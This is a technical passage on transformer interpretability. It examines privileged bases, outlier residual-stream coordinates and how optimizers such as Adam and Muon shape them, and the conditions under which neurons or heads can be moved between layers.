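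Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. One output feature is active on negation words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It depends mainly on products of negation features and negative-sentiment features in the input, so it acts like a logical AND. Its interaction matrix has two prominent eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, similar to the pair for the product x₁x₂. The two corresponding eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but in a broader test on three models, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features when they were active.

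The eigenvectors depend on the output direction u, so they do not give the layer a new basis to replace its neurons. Pearce and colleagues also warn that an eigenvector may not have a single meaning, particularly when many eigenvalues are large, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular. Sharkey considers any choice of directions here somewhat arbitrary, because linear maps do not imply a privileged basis.

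We also cannot rotate a bilinear layer's hidden space freely, as we can a head's values. If two neurons compute x₁² and x₂² and have the same write vector, their output depends only on x₁² + x₂², so we can rotate their read vectors together by any angle without changing it. If their write vectors point along different lines, the output contains x₁² and x₂² separately, and no rotation that mixes the read vectors preserves both. The neurons of a bilinear layer are therefore arbitrary only in special cases. They lose their special status mainly because we can analyze the layer exactly without using them.

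### A separate basis in every layer

No skip connection links the hidden space of one MLP to that of the next, so their coordinates are not tied together. In the smallest GPT-2 model, for example, we can reorder the 3,072 neurons in each of the 12 MLPs independently. Neuron 5 in layer 11 therefore does not correspond to neuron 5 in layer 12, whereas coordinate 5 of the residual stream is the same coordinate in both layers.

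Li and Shen's method for aligning two trained models follows this structure by fitting one rotation to all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream, and a separate reordering to each layer's neurons.

The activation function thus gives the MLP in each layer its own privileged basis. The changes in the table above act within this basis, so none of them can move a neuron to another layer. A matrix also can't mix the neurons of two layers, because their activations never form a single vector for it to act on.

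### The neuron basis seen from the residual stream

In the residual stream, a neuron's axis corresponds to a read vector (a column of W₁) and a write vector (a row of W₂). The basis of layer 12 therefore corresponds to one set of read directions and one set of write directions. If the layer is gated, there are two sets of read directions.

These sets are usually too large to be bases of the stream. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 read directions per layer in a 768-dimensional stream. At most 768 of them can be perpendicular to one another, so no rotation of the stream can align them all with coordinate axes. We can also write a stream vector as a combination of these directions in infinitely many ways. A layer's neurons therefore pick out a set of directions in the stream, but not a preferred set of axes.

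Each set belongs to one layer, but all the sets lie in the same space. If we rotate the stream, every read and write vector in the network rotates with it. The table shows the write vectors of two neurons before and after a 45-degree rotation.

| | Original | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Write vector of a neuron in layer 12 | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Write vector of a neuron in layer 13 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
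| Angle between them | 45 degrees | 45 degrees |

Before the rotation, the neuron in layer 12 writes to one coordinate and the neuron in layer 13 writes to both. After the rotation, the layer 12 neuron writes to both and the layer 13 neuron writes to one. The number of coordinates a neuron writes to therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. The angle between their write vectors doesn't, so it is a property of the network. So are the angles between read vectors and the dot products of write and read vectors, which set how strongly one neuron drives another.

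The conventions for normalization layers still apply, so read vectors must include the folded gains and, with LayerNorm, write vectors must have their mean subtracted. The activation function can require another convention. For tanh and SwiGLU, the sign of a neuron's write vector is arbitrary, so only the line along which the neuron writes is fixed. Flipping the sign turns an angle of 45 degrees into one of 135 degrees.

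With these conventions, a researcher can compare directions from different layers. If a neuron in layer 12 and one in layer 13 write along nearly the same line, they do so in every version of the network that the symmetries described so far can produce. Such a match doesn't make the neurons interchangeable, because their read vectors may differ and the stream changes between the two layers.

### Privileged does not mean meaningful

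The activation function ensures that a question such as "which texts activate this neuron?" has the same answer in every equivalent network that the symmetries produce, once we have matched the order, scale and sign of the neurons. The texts may still have nothing in common.

The main reason for doubt is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose feature A activates neuron 1, feature B activates neuron 2, and feature C activates both. ReLU fixes the two axes, but neuron 1 responds to both A and C, and no neuron responds only to C. A researcher looking for C would have to consider both neurons together.

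The elementwise function that fixes the axes also makes superposition easier because, as Sharkey explains, it can remove small amounts of interference between features whose directions overlap. Suppose a neuron receives 1 when one feature is present and 0.2 when another is. With a bias of −0.2, ReLU outputs 0.8 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Because the network can filter out this interference, it can represent more features without making many more errors. So a privileged basis favors features that align with neurons, but the filtering reduces the errors caused by spreading features over many neurons.

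Godfrey and colleagues found fewer recognizable units after rotating a ReLU network, which fits the first effect. But recognizable directions can exist without privileged axes. Of the two networks with no activation function at the tested position, one had more recognizable units after the rotation, though both had far fewer than the ReLU network.

Two separately trained networks also don't have to use the same neurons. Godfrey and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers from different random starting weights, then connected the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a map that could only reorder and rescale neurons. At all but one of the tested layers, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points from about 91%. With a map that could also mix neurons, accuracy hardly fell at all. The two networks therefore had many similar neurons, but some of what they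 shared was in combinations of neurons. Training determines both the function a network computes and the neurons that implement it, while the symmetries only relate networks that compute exactly the same function.

The strongest evidence that neurons are useful units in language models comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the other units' activations with their averages. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. When the units were instead coordinates of the MLP outputs, after W₂, the circuits had to be about 100 times larger.

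Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions and represent each activation vector as a combination of only a few of them. Circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary directions when effects were estimated with a standard method, but the two were about equally small with a newer method. This weakens the common view that individual neurons mix too many concepts to be useful units.

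The paper hypothesizes that neurons work better than output coordinates because the activation function gives them a privileged basis. The comparison is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because a layer also has several times more neurons than output coordinates. Small circuits also don't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron that helps choose between "is" and "are" may do something unrelated in other sentences. In a second task, the model had to find the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state. Changing the activations of these groups changed the model's answer, but the unit with a recognizable meaning was the group rather than the single neuron.

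## Preferred residual-stream coordinates in trained models

In trained models, a few coordinates of the residual stream, known as outlier coordinates, have much larger values than the rest. Tim Dettmers found some up to 20 times as large as any other. The activation function fixes the neuron axes in every MLP, but a pre-norm transformer with RMSNorm is symmetric under rotations of the residual stream once its gains are folded into the adjacent weights. We would therefore expect a strong feature to spread over many coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each.

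### Measuring alignment with the axes

In *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause of preferred coordinates. In a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of width 1,280, they counted the coordinates whose absolute value exceeded 6 at any point in a batch of 128 texts. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them, and the number grew with depth.

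Because such a threshold is arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the coordinates xⱼ of one token's stream vector, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = mean((xⱼ − μ)⁴) / (mean((xⱼ − μ)²))²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a stream vector resemble draws from a normal distribution, so the average kurtosis over many tokens should be close to 3. A single outlier coordinate raises a vector's kurtosis sharply. For example, a vector with 999 coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution and one coordinate equal to 30 has a kurtosis of about 225.

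The kurtosis of the trained model's residual-stream vectors was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation. The rotation preserves each vector's length, so kurtosis measures how strongly a vector's size is concentrated on the coordinate axes, not whether the vector has a dominant direction.

### Testing normalization and rounding

LayerNorm depends slightly on the choice of axes, because it subtracts the mean and has a separate gain for each coordinate. An RMSNorm with one learned scale for the whole vector treats all rotations alike. A model with this RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm trained equally well, and the tails of its activation distribution were, if anything, heavier.

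Another hypothesis was that a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. But randomly rotating the trained model's stream and adjusting the weights to match barely changed its loss of about 3.02.

Rounding could still matter during training. To test this, the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both trained as well as the original.

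| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's coordinates | Kurtosis in the coordinates the blocks read |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

With a shared rotation, the outliers appeared in the coordinates of the weight matrices, not those of the stream. This is strong evidence against rounding in the stream as the cause. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah considered Adam, the optimizer used to train the model, the most likely remaining cause because it treats each weight separately, but they did not test other optimizers.

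### How an optimizer can prefer certain axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second.

Rotating the residual stream rotates every read and write vector, and hence the vector w of all the network's weights. Let R be this rotation of the weights. The loss L doesn't change, so L(wR) = L(w), and by the chain rule the gradient at wR is ∇L(w)R. An SGD step with learning rate η then gives

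wR − η∇L(w)R = (w − η∇L(w))R

which is the rotated version of the original step. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, prove this for any rotation of a network's weights, including ones that change the loss function, and note that it also holds for SGD with momentum. If the initial weights come from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, SGD is equally likely to produce any rotated version of a trained model. It therefore has no preferred stream axes, as long as the architecture has no separate gain for each coordinate.

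Adam does not have this property. On its first step, both averages contain only the current gradient, so Adam moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of that weight's gradient. The table shows the step for two weights with gradient (1, 0.1), leaving out the learning rate and the minus sign. For the last column, we rotate the gradient by 45 degrees to (0.64, 0.78), apply the optimizer, and rotate the result back.

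| Optimizer | Step in the original coordinates | Step computed in rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Two equivalent models can therefore develop differently when trained with Adam. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs still doesn't affect how Adam trains the model, so Adam can favour the axes as a group but doesn't inherently favour coordinate 5 over coordinate 6. The argument also doesn't explain why a few coordinates grow especially large.

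### Comparing optimizers

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained 130-million-parameter GPT-2-style models with different optimizers in *From Attention to Activation*. The models in the table had a single gain per normalization layer and a modified softmax, which is explained below.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which averages only squared gradients | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
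| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps because SGD learns slowly, so their perplexity is hard to compare with that of the Adam models. Still, the model trained with momentum shows that good performance doesn't require strong outliers.

OrthoAdam multiplies each parameter's gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The weights stay in their usual coordinates. Since OrthoAdam keeps Adam's scaling but applies it along axes unrelated to those coordinates, the low kurtosis it produces is more direct evidence about the cause than the SGD results.

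The modified softmax adds 1 to the denominator, so a head's attention weights can sum to less than one. With ordinary softmax, the weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, and many heads attend mostly to the first token. The change reduced the share of head-and-query pairs that attended most to the first token from 53% to 2%.

OrthoAdam removed the outliers only when combined with both architectural changes. Kurtosis was 380.9 with a separate gain for each coordinate, which is unsurprising because these gains act along the stream's axes whichever optimizer trains them. With ordinary softmax and a single gain, kurtosis was 323.0. This is harder to explain because the attention scores don't depend on the stream's basis.

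Kaul and colleagues' longer training runs only partly support their view that first-token attention and outlier coordinates are unrelated phenomena that need separate solutions. In the GPT-2-style model with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, the outliers were mostly at the first token, where kurtosis was 446, compared with 20 at later tokens. But in a Llama-2-style model, OrthoAdam alone left kurtosis at later tokens almost unchanged, at 169.5 instead of 170.0. Adding the modified softmax lowered it to 6.9.

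The combination also worked in a larger GPT-2-style model with 1.4 billion parameters. Kurtosis at later tokens was 3.0, compared with 351.9 for Adam and ordinary softmax, and perplexity was almost the same. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised perplexity by 0.3, compared with 3,564 for Adam and ordinary softmax.

A low kurtosis may partly mean that the same large component is spread over more coordinates. In the 350-million-parameter model, the combination reduced kurtosis at later tokens from 161.8 to 3.1, but the largest coordinate still averaged 333. Among about a thousand normally distributed coordinates, the largest is typically a little over three standard deviations, so the standard deviation was roughly 100 and the vector's length was roughly 3,000. That length is comparable to the largest coordinate alone in the model trained with Adam, which averaged about 3,800.

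### Does Adam need the usual axes?

Maes and colleagues tested whether the usual axes help Adam. They rotated the gradients before passing them to Adam, then rotated the resulting updates back. A random rotation of all weights together slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for a small vision transformer. It had little effect on a ResNet-50, an image classifier without attention.

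Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron did not slow training. Mixing only the weights that come from the same neuron slowed it somewhat, and mixing all the weights in a matrix slowed it more. A rotation computed from the singular vectors of each matrix's gradient, and updated every 200 steps, made GPT-2 train faster than it did in the usual coordinates. The usual coordinates are therefore better for Adam than random ones, but they aren't the best available.

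In the 2023 experiments, models trained with rotations of the residual stream learned as well as the original, so the slowdown from rotating all the weights together doesn't mean that a transformer needs preferred stream coordinates. A rotation of the stream mixes only the entries within each read vector and within each write vector. Rotating all the weights together also mixes weights from different layers, which no change of the stream's basis does.

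### Why outliers can grow so large

Normalization may explain the size of the outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that each block receives a normalized vector, so a coordinate can grow very large without much effect on what the next block computes.

A large coordinate shrinks the others after normalization. Without gains, RMSNorm turns (3, 4, 0) into (1.04, 1.39, 0), but it turns (3, 4, 50) into (0.10, 0.14, 1.72). *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use outliers for this kind of rescaling and that the outliers are not mere artifacts, but Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates are an artifact of the optimizer. Both could be partly right, since the usefulness of a large component doesn't explain why it lies along an axis. A large component along any direction would rescale the vector equally well.

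In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found evidence that normalization contributes to outliers. Every normalization layer they tried produced outliers with Adam, including one without a learned gain. They then removed the normalization layers before the blocks, scaled down each block's output, and normalized queries and keys instead. At 1.2 billion parameters, the new model had the same perplexity as the standard one, 13.9, and its kurtosis was up to four orders of magnitude lower. (They computed kurtosis from each coordinate's average size over many inputs, so their values aren't comparable with those above.) A normalization layer that treats all directions alike can't select an axis, but it could help a coordinate grow once Adam has favoured the axes.

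### Optimizers that respect rotations

Muon is a newer optimizer that changes a weight matrix as a whole. It averages the gradients into a matrix G and uses approximately (GGᵀ)^(−1/2)G as the direction of its step, which sets all the nonzero singular values of G to 1. If we rotate the stream by M, the gradient of a write matrix becomes GM, and the step becomes

(GMMᵀGᵀ)^(−1/2)GM = (GGᵀ)^(−1/2)GM

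This is the original step, rotated by M. The same holds for read matrices, where the rotation acts from the left. Muon therefore has no preferred axes for these matrices. But developers typically still use Adam for the embeddings and biases, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes. The embedding table writes directly to the stream, so Adam could introduce preferred axes in the stream.

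*ARO* describes the related optimizers Muon, SOAP and SPlus as Adam-like methods that work in rotated coordinates. Their axes are the eigenvectors of GGᵀ, which rotate with the weights. The paper's own optimizer uses a different rotation, based on the current gradient and the previous rotation. In tests on models with up to 8 billion active parameters, it trained 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW, a common version of Adam, and 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast as Muon. It can also train the embeddings and the unembedding, which removes the remaining need for Adam. In its basic form, however, it rotates only one side of each matrix, so the step can still depend on the stream's axes if the other side faces the stream.

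He and colleagues found that optimizers such as SOAP reduce outliers. They used SOAP to train their model, which lacks standard normalization, and then rounded its weights and activations to 8 bits. At 125 million parameters, rounding raised perplexity from 14.71 to 14.87, compared with a rise from 16.00 to 63.4 in a standard model trained with Adam. The two models differ in both optimizer and architecture, so this comparison doesn't isolate SOAP's contribution.

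Training a model to have sparse weights, with most entries equal to zero, would also favour particular axes. Rotating the write vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). The sum of squares stays at 1, so ordinary weight decay is unaffected, but the number of nonzero entries rises from one to two and the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. Limiting or penalising either the number of nonzero entries or the sum of absolute values makes the training objective itself depend on the axes, so even SGD would have a preferred basis. All layers share the stream's coordinates, so this basis would be a compromise between their matrices.

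### The same coordinates at many depths

If each layer had its own preferred stream axes, different coordinates would stand out in different layers. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) looked for outlier coordinates in the attention weights of 11 trained models. A coordinate was an outlier in a layer if the norm of its weights was more than four standard deviations above the average. The table shows outliers in the attention output matrices, which write to the stream.

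| Model | Coordinate | Layers in which it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 3840 | 32 of 32 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1512 | 32 of 32 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 4055 | 30 of 32 |
| RoBERTa-base | 588 | 12 of 12 |
| BERT-base | 308 | 8 of 12 |
| OPT-125M | 638 | 7 of 12 |

Some coordinates also stand out in the matrices that read from the stream. In LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 2533 stands out in the query matrices of all 32 layers. This evidence is weaker, because a large query weight may only compensate for a small gain in the preceding normalization layer. The figures in the table don't have this problem, because the LLaMA models apply no gain between the output matrix and the skip connection.

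*BERT Busters* (2021), a study of BERT and related models, likewise attributes outliers to large gains and biases in the same coordinate throughout the network. Disabling these coordinates changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters but significantly reduced performance.

According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), one or a few early blocks write extreme activation values into certain coordinates, the skip connections carry these values through the middle layers, and late blocks cancel them by writing values of opposite sign. A single early block can therefore create an outlier that appears in 20 layers, along an axis that all layers share.

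The 2023 experiment with independent rotations suggests that sharing axes across layers also helps outliers form. When each layer had its own coordinates, the outliers almost disappeared, even though the same optimizer trained every layer. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah conclude that the layers establish the outliers together, each with only a small effect. Preferred stream coordinates therefore depend on many layers, unlike the neuron axes inside an MLP, which belong to a single layer.

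### Do separately trained models differ by a random rotation?

McCann (2026) claims in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that independently trained transformers compute the same function in residual-stream bases that differ by an almost uniformly random rotation. This seems at first to conflict with the existence of preferred axes. McCann tested a two-layer model with 104,448 parameters that analyses nested brackets, and nine versions of the small language model Pythia-70m, each trained from different random starting weights.

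For each pair of models, McCann ran both on the same texts, subtracted each coordinate's mean, and found the orthogonal matrix R that best mapped one set of stream vectors to the other. R was far from the identity matrix I. In the Pythia models, which have width 512, the distance ‖R − I‖ averaged 31.99, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A random rotation would give about √(2 × 512) = 32 on average. The eigenvalues of R were also distributed like those of random rotations.

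Neither result rules out a simple reordering of the coordinates. The squared distance from the identity is 2d minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries, so every reordering that moves all the coordinates also has a distance of exactly 32. The eigenvalues of a typical large reordering are spread almost as evenly as those of a random rotation. A third, more informative test measured the distance from R to the nearest reordering. This distance was 29.6, about as expected for a random rotation, whereas an exact reordering would have a distance of zero.

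So the models differ by more than a relabelling of coordinates, but each could still have a few preferred axes. Suppose each model has five outlier coordinates and R maps them exactly onto those of the other model, while everything else differs by a random rotation. The match would lower the distance to the nearest reordering by only about 0.15. We would expect the outliers to be at different positions in the two models, because Adam doesn't favour any particular coordinate. Subtracting the mean also hides part of the effect, because it removes any large value that is the same for all tokens.

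The claim that the models compute the same function up to a rotation has weaker support. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one Pythia model and applied it to the others. Without a rotation, its reconstructions in most layers were less accurate than using the vectors' mean. With the rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of their variance. But in the bracket model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors scored 94% to 98% on the same measure, so good reconstruction doesn't show that two models have the same features.

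A better test is whether the same features are active on the same tokens. In the Pythia models, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. A rotation accounts for part of the difference between separately trained models, but much remains.

The coordinates are more stable within a single training run than across separately trained models. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia run, ‖R − I‖ was 16.81 at layer 3, which corresponds to an average diagonal entry of R of 0.72. For separately trained models, the average is about zero.

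### Directions tied to the model's prediction

In a forum post based on a 2026 preprint, Guda proposes a different kind of privileged direction, defined by what the model predicts. If the model predicts "Paris", for example, the reference direction is the one the unembedding assigns to that token. This direction changes from prompt to prompt and rotates with the rest of the stream, so it doesn't single out any coordinate axes.

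Guda found that it lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which stream vectors vary most across prompts. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular, so these angles are slightly smaller than chance would produce, although Guda considers them surprisingly close to perpendicular.

Guda also removed the prediction direction, selected the remaining directions with the most variation, and scrambled them at about 70% of the model's depth. The generated text usually changed at the first or second token. When Guda scrambled a random 12-dimensional subspace instead, the text changed only after about 23 tokens on average. However, scrambling high-variance directions alters the vectors more than scrambling random ones. These results are preliminary because testing whether closeness to the prediction matters would require a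 control that changes the vectors by the same amount.

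## When a neuron or head can be moved to another layer

The changes of coordinates and transfers of factors described so far leave every neuron and head in its layer, whereas relocation moves one to another layer. This is conceivable because skip connections would let a neuron in layer 12 and a copy of it in layer 13 read from and write to the same residual stream. The move leaves the model's function unchanged if the blocks in between neither affect the neuron's input nor depend on its output.

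### Moving a neuron without normalization

A neuron in the MLP of layer ℓ has a read vector r, a bias b and a write vector w. If y is the stream vector that this MLP reads, the neuron adds φ(yr + b)w to the stream. To move the neuron, we delete r, b and w from this MLP and add them to the MLP of layer ℓ+1.

Between the old and the new position, the other neurons of the first MLP and its output bias add some vector m to the stream, and the attention block of layer ℓ+1 adds a vector a. The relocated neuron therefore receives (y + m + a)r + b instead of yr + b. Its write also arrives later, so the attention block and the other neurons of layer ℓ+1 no longer receive it. The network's output stays the same for every input if two conditions hold:

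1. Nothing written in between changes the neuron's input. The product with r is zero for every other write vector of the first MLP, for its output bias, and for every row of the matrices Oᵢ in layer ℓ+1.
2. Nothing in between reads the neuron's output. The product of w with the matrices Qᵢ, Kᵢ, Vᵢ and W₁ of layer ℓ+1 is zero.

These conditions depend only on products of write vectors with read vectors. A change of basis leaves such products unchanged, and rescaling a neuron or mixing the coordinates inside a head can't turn a nonzero product into zero or the reverse. So none of the symmetries described earlier can make a neuron that violates the conditions meet them.

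For generic weights, no working neuron meets these conditions. In the smallest GPT-2 model, r would have to be perpendicular to the write vectors of 3,071 other neurons. That many generic vectors span all 768 dimensions of the stream, so r must be 0. The second condition requires w = 0 for the same reason. Uniqueness theorems address whether a generic network could compute its function in some entirely different arrangement.

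The architecture also fixes the number of neurons in each MLP, so a neuron can move to the second MLP only if that MLP has an unused slot. Otherwise, we can swap two neurons if both meet the conditions.

In this example, the stream has four coordinates and there are two MLP layers. Neuron A reads the first coordinate and writes to the third, and neuron B reads the second and writes to the fourth. Both are ReLU neurons without biases, and the starting vector is (2, 3, 0, 0). In the last column of the table, we add one weight so that B also reads the third coordinate, which raises the dot product of A's write vector and B's read vector from 0 to 1.

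| Arrangement | Final stream, B does not read A | Final stream, B reads A |
|---|---|---|
| A in layer 1, B in layer 2 | (2, 3, 2, 3) | (2, 3, 2, 5) |
| Both in layer 2 | (2, 3, 2, 3) | (2, 3, 2, 3) |
| B in layer 1, A in layer 2 | (2, 3, 2, 3) | (2, 3, 2, 3) |

Without the extra weight, the layer numbers of A and B are arbitrary. With the weight, B receives 3 + 2 = 5 in the original order but only 3 in the other two arrangements, because A has not yet written its output when B reads. This difference appears only when A is active. For the starting vector (−2, 3, 0, 0), A outputs zero and all three arrangements give the same result, so a test on a few inputs could miss the difference.

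### Moving an attention head

The same two conditions apply to a head that moves from the attention block of layer ℓ to that of layer ℓ+1. The other heads and the MLP of layer ℓ write between the head's old and new reading points, so the products of their write matrices and the MLP's output bias with the head's Q, K and V must be zero. The MLP of layer ℓ and the other heads of layer ℓ+1 read between the head's old and new writing points, so the product of the head's O with their read matrices must be zero.

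A head takes its keys and values from other tokens, so it also depends on what the blocks between the two layers write at those tokens. The matrix conditions cover this because the weights are the same for every token. Both layers must use the same mask and position encoding. With grouped-query attention, the whole group must move together.

Many heads can't move past one another because one reads what the other writes. For example, Elhage and colleagues found that an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to copy information about each token's predecessor. Exchanging the two heads would break this mechanism.

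### Two obstacles from normalization

In a pre-norm transformer, moving a neuron to another layer changes the normalization gains applied to its input. Folding all gains into the read vectors before the move solves this, but the division by the root mean square is harder to handle.

Suppose a neuron reads the sum of the first two coordinates of a three-coordinate stream, and a block between its old and new positions writes only to the third coordinate. Without normalization, this write would not affect the neuron. With RMSNorm it does:

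| Stream vector | Root mean square | Neuron's input |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.816 | 2.449 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 1.414 | 1.414 |

Rescaling the read vector can compensate for the block only if the block has the same effect on the stream's length for every token. The block may write 1 for one token and 2 for another, and no single factor corrects both. A ReLU neuron without a bias would still be active on the same tokens. With a bias of −2.2, it would output 0.249 for the first vector in the table and zero for the other two.

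The second obstacle is that moving a neuron to a later layer can change the inputs to the blocks in between. Suppose the moved neuron writes 1 to the third coordinate of the stream, and a neuron in between reads only the first. Before the move, the stream at the in-between neuron is (1, 1, 1), and that neuron receives 1 after RMSNorm. After the move, the stream there is still (1, 1, 0), and the neuron receives 1.225.

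An exact relocation would therefore also require these writes to leave the length of the stream vector unchanged. A write can do this, for example by turning a coordinate from 1 into −1, but it would have to do so for every token. In post-norm models, a delayed write would also miss the rescaling that normalization applies to the stream itself between blocks.

These errors can still be small. A write 5% as long as the stream vector increases the vector's length by about 0.1% if it is perpendicular to the vector, and by 5% if it points in the same direction.

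### A circuit spread over many layers

A whole circuit can be moved to another layer without changing the model's output if the circuit's weights keep its inputs and outputs separate. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) defines a circuit called the universal AND, which takes m features, each present (1) or absent (0), and computes the AND of every pair. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs.

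A neuron can compute the AND of two features as ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both are present. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the harder case in which an MLP has far fewer neurons than pairs of features. If only a few features are present at a time, each neuron can help compute the AND of many pairs, and a linear readout recovers each AND from several neurons.

For example, if one neuron computes ReLU(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ − 1) and another computes ReLU(v₁ + v₂ + v₄ − 1), their average is 1 when features 1 and 2 are present and at most 0.5 for any other pair. A larger circuit averages over many neurons that read features 1 and 2 and a random selection of the others, each included with probability 0.1. The average is still 1 for features 1 and 2 but only about 0.1 for features 1 and 3.

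We can spread such a circuit over a network that consists of MLP layers with skip connections and no normalization:

1. Divide the stream into two subspaces. One holds the m input features, and the other has one dimension for each pair.
2. Take the circuit built for a single MLP and fold its linear readout into the write vectors. Every neuron then reads only from the input subspace and writes only to the output subspace.
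3. Assign each neuron to a randomly chosen layer.

The neurons read from an input subspace that none of them writes to, so each neuron receives the same input in any layer. Since no neuron reads the output subspace, the layer in which one neuron writes there doesn't affect the others. After the last layer, the residual stream is exactly what a single MLP with all the neurons would have produced, including that MLP's small errors. If each layer has room for all n neurons, they can be arranged over L layers in Lⁿ ways, all with the same output.

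Suppose the first example neuron is in layer 3 and the second is in layer 9, and each writes half its activation to the dimension for "1 and 2". The table shows the value in that dimension.

| Features present | After layer 3 | After layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |

After layer 3, this dimension has the same value for "1 and 2" as for "1 and 3". The AND can be distinguished only after layer 9, but layer 9 doesn't compute it alone, because its neuron responds as strongly to "1 and 4" as to "1 and 2". This is cross-layer superposition, and it makes "layer 9 computes the AND" false even for these weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream between the two layers would find only a partial sum. Crosscoders, whose units cover several layers, are one response to this problem.

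Neurons can be moved only when the weights allow it, so this freedom is not a symmetry of the architecture. Every read weight on the output subspace and every write weight on the input subspace must be exactly zero, which holds only on a set of measure zero. A single nonzero weight can make one neuron depend on another, as in the four-coordinate example. RMSNorm also makes the result inexact, because each write to the output subspace increases the norm of the residual stream, which shrinks the inputs to later neurons.

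The construction also needs a wide residual stream, since 768 dimensions have room for at most 38 features and their 703 pairs. The construction proves that cross-layer superposition is possible but gives no evidence that training produces it.

### When layers are nearly independent

Trained weights rarely contain exact zeros, so the practical question is how much the output changes when we move something. Let gᵢ(x) be everything that layer i adds to a stream vector x. A later layer j then receives x + gᵢ(x), and the two layers together produce

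x + gᵢ(x) + gⱼ(x + gᵢ(x))

If both layers read x, so that they run in parallel, the result is x + gᵢ(x) + gⱼ(x). The difference is the interaction term

δ = gⱼ(x + gᵢ(x)) − gⱼ(x)

We can expand gⱼ around x, the input without the earlier layer's write. To first order, δ ≈ gᵢ(x)Jⱼ(x), where Jⱼ(x) is the d × d matrix of derivatives of gⱼ at x. For a layer with only a ReLU MLP and no normalization, this is

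δ ≈ Σₖ (gᵢ(x)rₖ) wₖ

where the sum runs over the later layer's active neurons. Each term contains the product of the earlier layer's write with a later neuron's read vector, which is the product that the second relocation condition requires to be zero. The approximation is exact if no neuron switches on or off. In the four-coordinate example with the extra weight, δ is (0, 0, 0, 2), which is the difference between the stream with A and B in sequence and the stream with both in layer 2.

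Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, extend this to a network of n layers whose writes are all multiplied by a number λ:

x + λ Σᵢ gᵢ(x) + λ² Σᵢ<ⱼ gᵢ(x)Jⱼ(x) + terms of order λ³ and higher

The first two parts describe all layers running in parallel on the network's input. The order of the layers first matters in the third part, which has one term for every pair of layers. An ordinary transformer has λ = 1, so nothing guarantees that the higher terms are small. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so even weak interactions can add up.

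If all the blocks are linear, the expansion is exact and finite. With two blocks that add xA and xB, we get

x(I + A)(I + B) = x + xA + xB + xAB

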